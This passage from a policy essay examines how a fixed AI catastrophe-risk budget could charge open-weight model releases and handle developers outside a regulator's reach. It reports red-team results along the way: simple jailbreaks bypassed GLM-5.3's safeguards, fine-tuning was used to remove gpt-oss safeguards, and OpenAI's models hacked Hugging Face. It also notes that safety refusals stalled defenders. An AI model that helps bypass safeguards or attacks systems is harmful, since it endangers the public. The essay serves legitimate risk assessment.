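This problem grows when shares shrink. Suppose developer E publishes a model whose copies pose a 0.1% risk each year. If the number of developers grows from five to ten, E's equal share falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the old copies use all of it. E would have to shut down its hosted models, or the other nine developers would have to accept smaller shares so that E could keep them running.

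The risk from existing copies can also change. It may fall as software companies fix the weaknesses that a model can exploit, or rise as more people become able to run the model. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need a lot of computing power and expertise, which for now limits serious misuse mostly to well-resourced groups. Cheaper hardware would weaken that protection, and the developer couldn't replace it.

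### Four ways to charge for the same release

No government appears to have accounting rules for this, so the numbers below are invented. Developer X publishes a model, and people who misuse the copies create a 0.10% risk of catastrophe each year. In the second year, other people's modified versions raise that to 0.15%. Developer Y then publishes a very similar model. On its own, Y's model would also pose a 0.10% risk, but most people who might misuse it can already use X's, so it adds only 0.01 percentage points. The table shows how much of the budget X and Y would use together under each rule.

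| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge once, at release | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Charge every year | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Charge every year, including for modified versions | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Charge every year, but only for what each release adds | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Actual risk | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.16% |

A single charge is easy to administer. But by year 3, the regulator's accounts show no risk from either model, although the actual risk is 0.16%. If the regulator allocates that 0.16% to other developers, total risk will reach about 1.16%. It could instead charge X upfront for the model's whole expected life. However, five years at 0.10% would use half of one year's budget, and nobody knows how long people will keep using the copies. A lifetime charge would make more sense if the budget covered a decade.

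Charging for a release every year means old releases still count, but the charges add up. If another similar model came out each year, ten of them would use the whole 1% budget in the tenth year and leave no room for hosted models. Yet each later model adds only 0.01 percentage points of risk, so the actual risk from all ten would be about 0.24%, including the modified versions of X's model. The charges would be much more accurate if each new model could help with something dangerous that no earlier one could, because the risks would then overlap less.

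Charging X for modified versions gives it a reason to make its safeguards hard to remove. But X can't see what people do with the copies, and there may be very many modified versions. AI Frontiers' commentary counted more than 38,000 based on models from the French company Mistral, in addition to those based on Llama and Qwen. The regulator could instead charge whoever modifies the model. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice treats a company that significantly changes a model's abilities or systemic risk as its provider. That could work for registered companies, but the regulator couldn't charge an anonymous criminal. It might be more practical to estimate before release how dangerous skilled people could make the model, and to charge X 0.15% from the start.

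If developers pay only for the risk they add, then at the earlier price of $45 million for each 0.01% of risk, X would pay $450 million a year and Y would pay $45 million for almost the same model. If Y had published a week before X, their bills would have been reversed, so the rising baseline would again give developers a reason to wait.

The regulator could remove the advantage of going second by averaging each model's added risk over every possible order of release, a method economists call the Shapley value. X adds 0.10 percentage points if it goes first and 0.01 if it goes second, so its charge is the average, 0.055. Y gets the same charge, and the two charges add up to the full 0.11 points. With ten similar models, each would be charged 0.019 points. If the regulator also included modified versions and repeated the calculation every year, the charges would match the actual risk. But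 the regulator would need a good estimate of how much the models overlap, and each developer's charge would keep changing as others released models.

### Estimating the charge before release

OpenAI ran an early worst-case test before it published the gpt-oss models in August 2025. Because outsiders could remove the models' safeguards, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone could make them. They trained the models further on biology and hacking tasks, then compared them with other open and closed models.

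Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. The best models came within five points of the researchers' estimate for human experts. OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add some biological capability.

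The four rules would lead to very different charges for this result. If the regulator charged only for added risk, gpt-oss would use very little of the budget, because people could already download similar models. If it charged for the model's full risk, a score close to that of human experts could lead to a large charge.

To measure added risk, the regulator would have to compare a new release with what malicious people can actually use, not with the most capable model. AI Frontiers' commentary notes that OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models, including GPT-5. But a closed model with good filters gives a would-be attacker much less help than an unfiltered model of the same ability.

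By 2026, open models could do much more. In July, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. But it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases.

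Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the most capable American models completed 28.5 with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows that the model can attack small, poorly protected systems, but not that it can attack well-defended ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but Kimi K3 had no verified successes on a harder set of problems.

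According to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a report for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, went further and could build complete, working attacks on software without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government testers had also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

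Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights in November, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Before accepting a lower estimate of the model's risk, a regulator would have to check whether further training could restore that ability.

If each release were charged only for the risk it added, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would each have been charged something for hacking, because each was better at it than the open models before it. Kimi K3.1 Pro might have been charged almost nothing for hacking if GLM-5.3 was still better at it. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was the stronger model overall, so it could have added to some other risk, such as biological weapons.

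### What defenders can do with a few months

Open models usually reach a given level of ability some months after closed ones. Epoch AI calculated that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October) reports a lag of six to seven months for hacking alone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares general ability on 3 December. The table also includes AISI's July estimate.

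| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | The best at each time | 4 months on average |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 177 days |

Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

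AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability had narrowed by July. The larger October figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Attackers may also care about price. In AISI's network tests, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, and a full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude.

The lag before an open-weight release helps defenders only if they can use the closed model in the meantime. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the roughly five months before GLM-5.3 gave everyone else a similar ability. Defenders outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview during that time.

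Software developers also have to get their fixes to users. Open-source developers often publish a fix before it reaches users in an update, and anyone can study the fix to work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Faster updates would help more than a longer lag between open and closed models, which would not solve the problem because each new fix reveals another weakness.

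A few months help much less against biological weapons, because vaccination can take years. Governments could still use the time to tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

There is some early evidence of what happens when the lag ends. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisited an earlier argument that a leak of Mythos in April would have sped up existing cyber risks but not transformed them. At that point, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little visible change. Later in October, developers disclosed so many serious vulnerabilities that people called it "Black October". Lambert, who supports open models, largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Most of these incidents wouldn't count against a catastrophe budget, but they can show whether defenders are keeping up.

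A regulator could also charge less for releases that leave defenders more time. It might charge X for 0.10% if X published its weights immediately after the first closed model with the same ability, and for 0.06% if X waited six months. The discount would make sense only if somebody used those months to fix vulnerabilities, so the regulator could make it depend on how many of the known ones companies had repaired.

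### Whether openness should earn credit

In some ways, open models reduce the same risks that the budget covers. Outsiders can inspect them and find hidden flaws, and AISI uses them for some of its safety research. Defenders can also run them on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities.

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach because American models had refused due to their safeguards. Z.ai has since offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the Hugging Face case to argue that closed models can fail defenders when they need help most.

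A regulator that ignored defensive uses of a model would overestimate its risk. Suppose attackers' use of X's model adds 0.10 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, and defenders' use of it removes 0.03. The regulator should charge X 0.07 percentage points, because the budget is supposed to measure the change in the probability of catastrophe. A hosted model that helped defenders would deserve the same deduction, so the deduction doesn't reward openness.

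The regulator would need to measure benefits and harms against the same baseline. If Y's model adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do with X's, it probably adds almost nothing for defenders either. The credit should also cover only the benefits that open weights provide beyond those of controlled access. If American companies had given Hugging Face's investigators a version that would help them, GLM-5.2 would have made less difference. A credit for better cyber defence shouldn't offset a biological risk, just as a pollution offset has to cover the same pollutant.

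The benefits of wider access don't make a catastrophe less likely. Open models let people adapt AI to languages and professions that large companies neglect, and they increase competition. These are good reasons to give open releases a larger share of the budget or to set a higher ceiling. But if the regulator subtracted these benefits from X's 0.10%, the accounts would show less risk than the public faced. Lower concentration of power does reduce a risk, but the regulator should credit it only if the budget also counts seizures of power.

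Credits are harder to administer because developers would ask for them before release, when the defensive benefits are still a forecast and developers have every reason to be optimistic. The regulator could charge for attackers' use first and grant the credit a year later, once defenders could show what they had fixed. If a credit proved mistaken, the regulator could withdraw it from a hosted model's developer and order the developer to cut its risk, but with published weights it would have to take the missing 0.03 points from other developers' shares.

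### How the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework treats open releases

Tse and colleagues' framework deals with similar problems for individual releases, though they don't propose a shared budget. It adapts a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets out unacceptable outcomes and the early warnings that should trigger stronger safeguards.

They recommend stricter limits for an open model than for an equally capable hosted one, because more people can misuse it and its developer can't add safeguards later. They also want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into. The limit should depend partly on society's ability to withstand attacks, so the same model might become acceptable once defences improve.

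The results put a model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model.
- In the yellow zone, it should restrict or stage the release, for example by starting with approved researchers.
- In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a published model later turns out to belong here, only other people's defences can reduce the harm.

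The scrutiny a model needs also depends on its marginal risk. A model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit. One at about the same level needs standard tests, and one "well below the frontier" needs only simpler tests and self-governance.

This scale could miss the releases that add the most risk. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it gave people an ability that no earlier open model had. If a regulator counted six months as "well below the frontier", it would give the model the lightest scrutiny when the release made the greatest difference. The framework's rule for the red zone reduces this danger because the rule applies regardless of how capable closed models are.

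Tse and colleagues present the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, because Z.ai first gave access to vetted security partners and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Fasano and colleagues, however, concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a staged release gives defenders time but doesn't make the published model harder to misuse. Each company also has a commercial interest in its own version.

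AI Frontiers' earlier commentary treats uncertainty as a reason to permit a release, whereas Tse and colleagues treat it as one reason for stricter limits. Suppose a release might add between 0.02 and 0.2 percentage points of risk. The developer could probably publish it under the commentary's approach, but under Tse and colleagues' framework the wide range would be a reason to restrict access first. Zhang adds that agreeing on a baseline for measuring marginal risk is often difficult, so two careful evaluators could produce different ranges for the same model.

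They also differ on which risks to count. Tse and colleagues don't list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei includes alignment problems among the dangers that may be greater in open models, since nobody can monitor all the copies. If a budget covered loss of control, this disagreement alone could greatly change the charge for a release.

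Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up. They ask developers to review their limits periodically but do not set a limit on the total increase.

Staged release would still be useful under a fixed budget, because a developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but can't take published weights back. If the regulator didn't know whether a release would use 0.02% or 0.2% of the budget, it could require six months of hosted access first. At worst, users would wait six months for a fairly safe model. If the regulator instead approved the release based on the lower estimate and the higher one was correct, other developers might have to reduce their own risk for years to offset the extra 0.18 percentage points.

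## Whether a budget can hold when some developers are outside it

A regulator can charge a company in its own country for publishing a model's weights, but an American regulator can't charge Moonshot AI in Beijing for publishing Kimi K3. Americans can still download that model, and so can anyone planning to attack them. The calculations so far assume that the regulator controls every developer whose risk counts towards the 1%, but some developers will be foreign, too small for the law to cover, or anonymous. Supporters and critics of a fixed budget disagree about whether the limit is still worth having if it doesn't apply to these developers.

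### When outsiders use most of the budget

Suppose developers beyond the regulator's reach pose a combined risk of 0.6%. If the 1% ceiling covers all AI risk to the public, about 0.4% is left for the five regulated developers, or 0.08% each. They would have to cut their risk by 60%, even though none had become less careful and no new company had opened in their country.

| Risk from outsiders | Equal share for each of the five | Total if the five stay at 0.2% |
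|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201% | 0.996% |
| 0.2% | 0.161% | 1.19% |
| 0.6% | 0.081% | 1.59% |
| 0.9% | 0.020% | 1.89% |
| 1% | Nothing | 1.99% |

The regulator would also have to estimate the risk from companies it can't inspect. It can test published weights, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, but it can't easily find out how a foreign company controls its unreleased models. If its estimate of the outside risk is wrong by 0.1 percentage points, each of the five 0.08% shares is wrong by 0.02 points, or a quarter of the share.

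A domestic company that opposes regulation currently has a reason to emphasise how advanced its foreign competitors are. If the budget counted risk from outside developers, convincing the regulator of this could shrink the company's own share.

### Three ways to treat outside risk

A regulator that counts outside risk keeps the public's total exposure fixed, but domestic shares then depend on what foreign companies do. Argentina's radiation scheme counted outside sources by leaving part of the dose limit for installations elsewhere. Its regulators could plan for growth in those sources, but an AI regulator might see outside risk double in a year. If outside risk alone reached the 1% limit, the regulator would have to close all five domestic developers and admit no new ones. A foreign government could in effect shut down another country's AI industry by letting its own companies be careless.

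Excluding outside risk is much easier. The five keep their 0.2% shares and the regulator enforces a 1% limit on them alone, as a country can cap its own carbon emissions without controlling anyone else's. But this fixes only the domestic contribution. Total risk starts at about 1.6% and rises whenever outside developers become more dangerous. If the public had agreed to a 1% risk of catastrophe, it would face a higher risk than it agreed to. The regulator could at least publish both figures so that nobody mistakes the domestic limit for the total risk. It would also need a better reason for leaving out the 0.6% than the familiar argument that other people's risk is unavoidable.

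The remaining choice is to negotiate a budget that includes the outsiders. Everyone could cut their risk by 37.5% to bring the total from 1.6% down to 1%, which would leave each of the five at 0.125% and the outsiders together at 0.375%. If all the outsiders were in one other country, its government might prefer an equal split of 0.5% per country. The five would then get only 0.1% each, while the outsiders would only have to go from 0.6% to 0.5%. The negotiators of Plan A's international compute cap would face a similar dispute. An agreed limit would stay fixed only as long as the agreement lasted and each side could check the other's compliance. If a third country stayed out, the members would have to decide whether to count its risk.

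A regulator could combine these approaches by counting outside risk but guaranteeing each domestic developer at least 0.1%. If outsiders contributed 0.6%, the total would be about 1.1%, and the government would have to announce that total risk had exceeded the ceiling. This is more honest than leaving outsiders out of the count, but a limit that can be exceeded in this way is not really fixed.

### Whom the current rules cover

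No existing rule divides a risk budget, but several define which developers count as frontier developers, and a budget would probably start from similar definitions.

California's law has two thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also write and follow a safety framework. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

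The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that administers the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

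The EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also classify a model below it as a systemic risk. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. It applies to foreign companies that put their models on the EU market.

The White House accord of September 2026 has no threshold. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026)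 reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Entrants it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers of efficient models below the compute threshold; start-ups with little revenue escape the main duties |
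| New York's RAISE Act | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same, plus models with no link to the state |
| EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Smaller models that nobody has designated, and models not offered in the EU |
| White House accord | Six companies that volunteered | Every other company |

The gap in the accord already matters for open-weight models, because Moonshot and Amazon, which make the leading Chinese and American ones, have not signed it.

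A law can also cover a developer that the state cannot force to comply. New York's definition could include a Chinese model running on a server in Manhattan, if the model and its developer were both above the thresholds. But the state can seek at most $1 million for a first violation, and a company with no American offices or customers might ignore the fine.

California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might require more legislation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so a budget that used this definition could leave out a government's own AI project.

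### Compute, revenue or the company itself

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that policymakers be able to replace the measure a threshold uses as well as update its number.

An advantage of compute is that a developer can usually predict before training whether a model will pass the threshold. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which was trained to reason before answering and does better with more computing time. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly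 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Counting the operations is also harder than it sounds. A regulator has to decide whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute used in a failed training run that the developer had to restart. If a model above the threshold produces a much more efficient design, the regulator must decide whether the next model, trained on less compute with that design, should count too. Each answer gives developers a different way to stay just below the threshold.

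Revenue is easier to measure and keeps most small companies out of the system, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up could spend billions of investors' dollars on a frontier model and have no revenue. Under the California and New York laws, it would not have the main duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. New York originally defined large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced that definition with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

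Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI companies rather than individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The rules would apply to a covered company's security, staff vetting and internal use of AI, as well as to the models it released.

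Regulating developers rather than individual models suits a risk budget, because each developer's share has to cover everything it does. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a powerful AI agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but someone could combine them. A regulator that counted each model's risk separately could miss the risk from the combination.

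The table applies each test on its own to four invented companies:

| Entrant | Over 10²⁶ operations? | Over $500 million in revenue? | Over $1 billion in AI research spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that spends $3 billion on a very large model and has no customers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retailer with $20 billion in sales that spends $600 million on a large model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Efficient laboratory that spends $200 million on a smaller but very capable model | No | No | No |
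| Small group that removes the safeguards from a downloaded model | No | No | No |

A company could try to avoid the spending test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could deal with this with common-control tests like those in banking law, especially since the two estimate that there are only five to ten American frontier developers. California and New York already add affiliates' revenue together.

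The last two rows of the table describe a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may not be enough if models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons. They consider strict controls on who may possess powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt the controls would work without close international cooperation. They say they have no "very good answer" for risky AI behind the frontier, although they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

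### How capable entrants slip below a fixed threshold

Falling costs can let more companies every year afford a laboratory like the efficient one in the table. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall is for the cost of getting answers from models. Training costs may fall at a different rate, so a regulator can't use the estimate to predict exactly when a dangerous model will drop below a training threshold, but even a much slower decline would be a problem.

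Suppose training a model to have a certain dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today, and that requirement falls threefold a year. After one year, it would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American thresholds. After three years, it would be about 7.4 × 10²⁴, which is also below the EU's. If the requirement fell as quickly as the price of answers has, it would drop below the American thresholds within a few months and the EU's in a little over a year.

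A spending threshold has the same weakness. A research programme that costs $2 billion today would cost about $670 million next year if costs fell threefold, or about $150 million if they fell 13-fold. The leading companies would probably still pass a $1 billion threshold, because they tend to spend their savings on better models. The threshold would therefore still cover the leaders but miss companies that had reached the leaders' level of a year earlier. That may be acceptable for rules about the newest dangers, but a budget has to include everyone who poses a substantial risk, including companies several months behind.

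A regulator could lower its threshold every year, but the rules would then cover more and more harmless models. California requires a yearly review of its definitions from January 2027. The review must consider whether developers can predict if the definitions will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. The reviewers can only recommend that the legislature make changes, so the thresholds could easily become outdated.

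A developer can also reach a high level of ability cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The New York State Senate's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model, however little compute they used, but the definition in the amended law doesn't include that clause. A risk budget would probably need a similar clause and a power to designate dangerous models individually, as the European Commission can.

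### Chinese models in American companies

American companies already use powerful models from developers that American regulators don't control. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported that companies across the economy use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their report attributes the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier.

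IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes two American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimates that it would need six months to replace one of them. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models.

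The committees compare this with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose equipment American telephone companies bought for years before the government paid to remove it. They expect that removing Chinese models later would also take years and cost billions of dollars, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

The report is mainly about economic dependence and national security, and it doesn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe. An assistant that answers questions about holiday rentals probably adds almost nothing to the 0.6% in the example. But even if every American developer stayed within its share, anyone in the country could still download Qwen or Kimi K3, and the regulator wouldn't know how many people had.

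A regulator could reach some of these users by regulating the companies that run the models. It could require Airbnb and DoorDash to say which models they use, and require cloud companies to add safeguards to the models they host. These rules would cover most legitimate businesses, but not someone who privately ran a model to attack those businesses.

### When partial coverage still lowers risk

David Sacks raised the usual objection to domestic limits after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules" if the United States slows itself down.

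Supporters of regulation can reply that a limit doesn't have to cover everyone to reduce risk. Without a limit, the five domestic developers and the outsiders together pose a risk of about 1.6%. If the five cut their combined risk from 1% to 0.4% and the outsiders' risk doesn't change, the total falls to about 1%. The actual reduction depends on leakage, the fraction of the domestic reduction that reappears elsewhere because users, staff or investment have moved.

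Let ℓ be that fraction and H the combined risk of the domestic developers after the cut. Ignoring the tiny overlap between developers, the outsiders' risk in percentage points becomes

O = 0.6 + ℓ(1 − H)

To keep the total at 1%, H + O must equal 1, which gives

H = (0.4 − ℓ) / (1 − ℓ)

| Leakage | Outsiders' risk after the cut | Share for each of the five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60% | 0.080% |
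| 10% | 0.67% | 0.067% |
| 25% | 0.80% | 0.040% |
| 40% | 1.00% | Nothing |

With leakage of 25%, the five developers have to cut their risk by 80% instead of 60%, because a quarter of the risk they cut reappears abroad. If leakage is above 40%, the regulator can't meet the ceiling even by closing all five. At 50%, closing them would reduce total risk only from 1.6% to 1.1%. Partial coverage would therefore lower risk, as its supporters argue, but it couldn't guarantee a fixed total, which is the critics' objection.

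At 100% leakage, risk only moves from one country to another. Leakage can exceed 100% if the outsiders are less careful, as in the earlier example of the careful company that withdrew.

Leakage is likely to be low for accidents inside a company, because a foreign developer has no particular reason to contain its AI agents worse if a domestic one contains its agents better. For misuse, leakage is likely to be high when an equally capable open model is available, because a malicious user can switch to it at once. When only closed models have a dangerous ability, strict safeguards on them can keep that ability from most attackers until open models catch up, which has recently taken six or seven months for hacking.

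How many customers a developer loses depends partly on how it reduces its risk. Most customers won't notice a better filter against weapons research. If the developer instead delays its next model by a year, or raises prices to pay for a share of the budget, many customers may move to a competitor outside the system. The developer may then also lose revenue that would have paid for safety research.

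Access to a large market can bring some outsiders under the limit. A foreign company that wants European or New York customers may have to follow the local rules wherever it trains its models. Market access is a much weaker incentive for a developer that gives its weights away, which may have no local sales to lose.

Domestic developers can also reduce outside risk directly. The House committees say that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. If better protection against this copying lowered the outsiders' risk from 0.6% to 0.5%, each of the five developers' shares could rise from 0.08% to 0.1%. All five would therefore have a reason to pay for the protection, though it wouldn't reduce the risk from models that people had already downloaded.

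No study appears to have measured leakage from frontier AI regulation. Becker and Henderson found that some factories opened in counties with looser air pollution rules, but building a factory elsewhere takes much longer than downloading a model. American companies adopted Chinese models for their price and flexibility before any risk budget existed, so abandoning domestic limits would not by itself bring those companies back. A regulator could find out how much a budget added to this switching by asking companies which models they used before and after it took effect, and why they switched.
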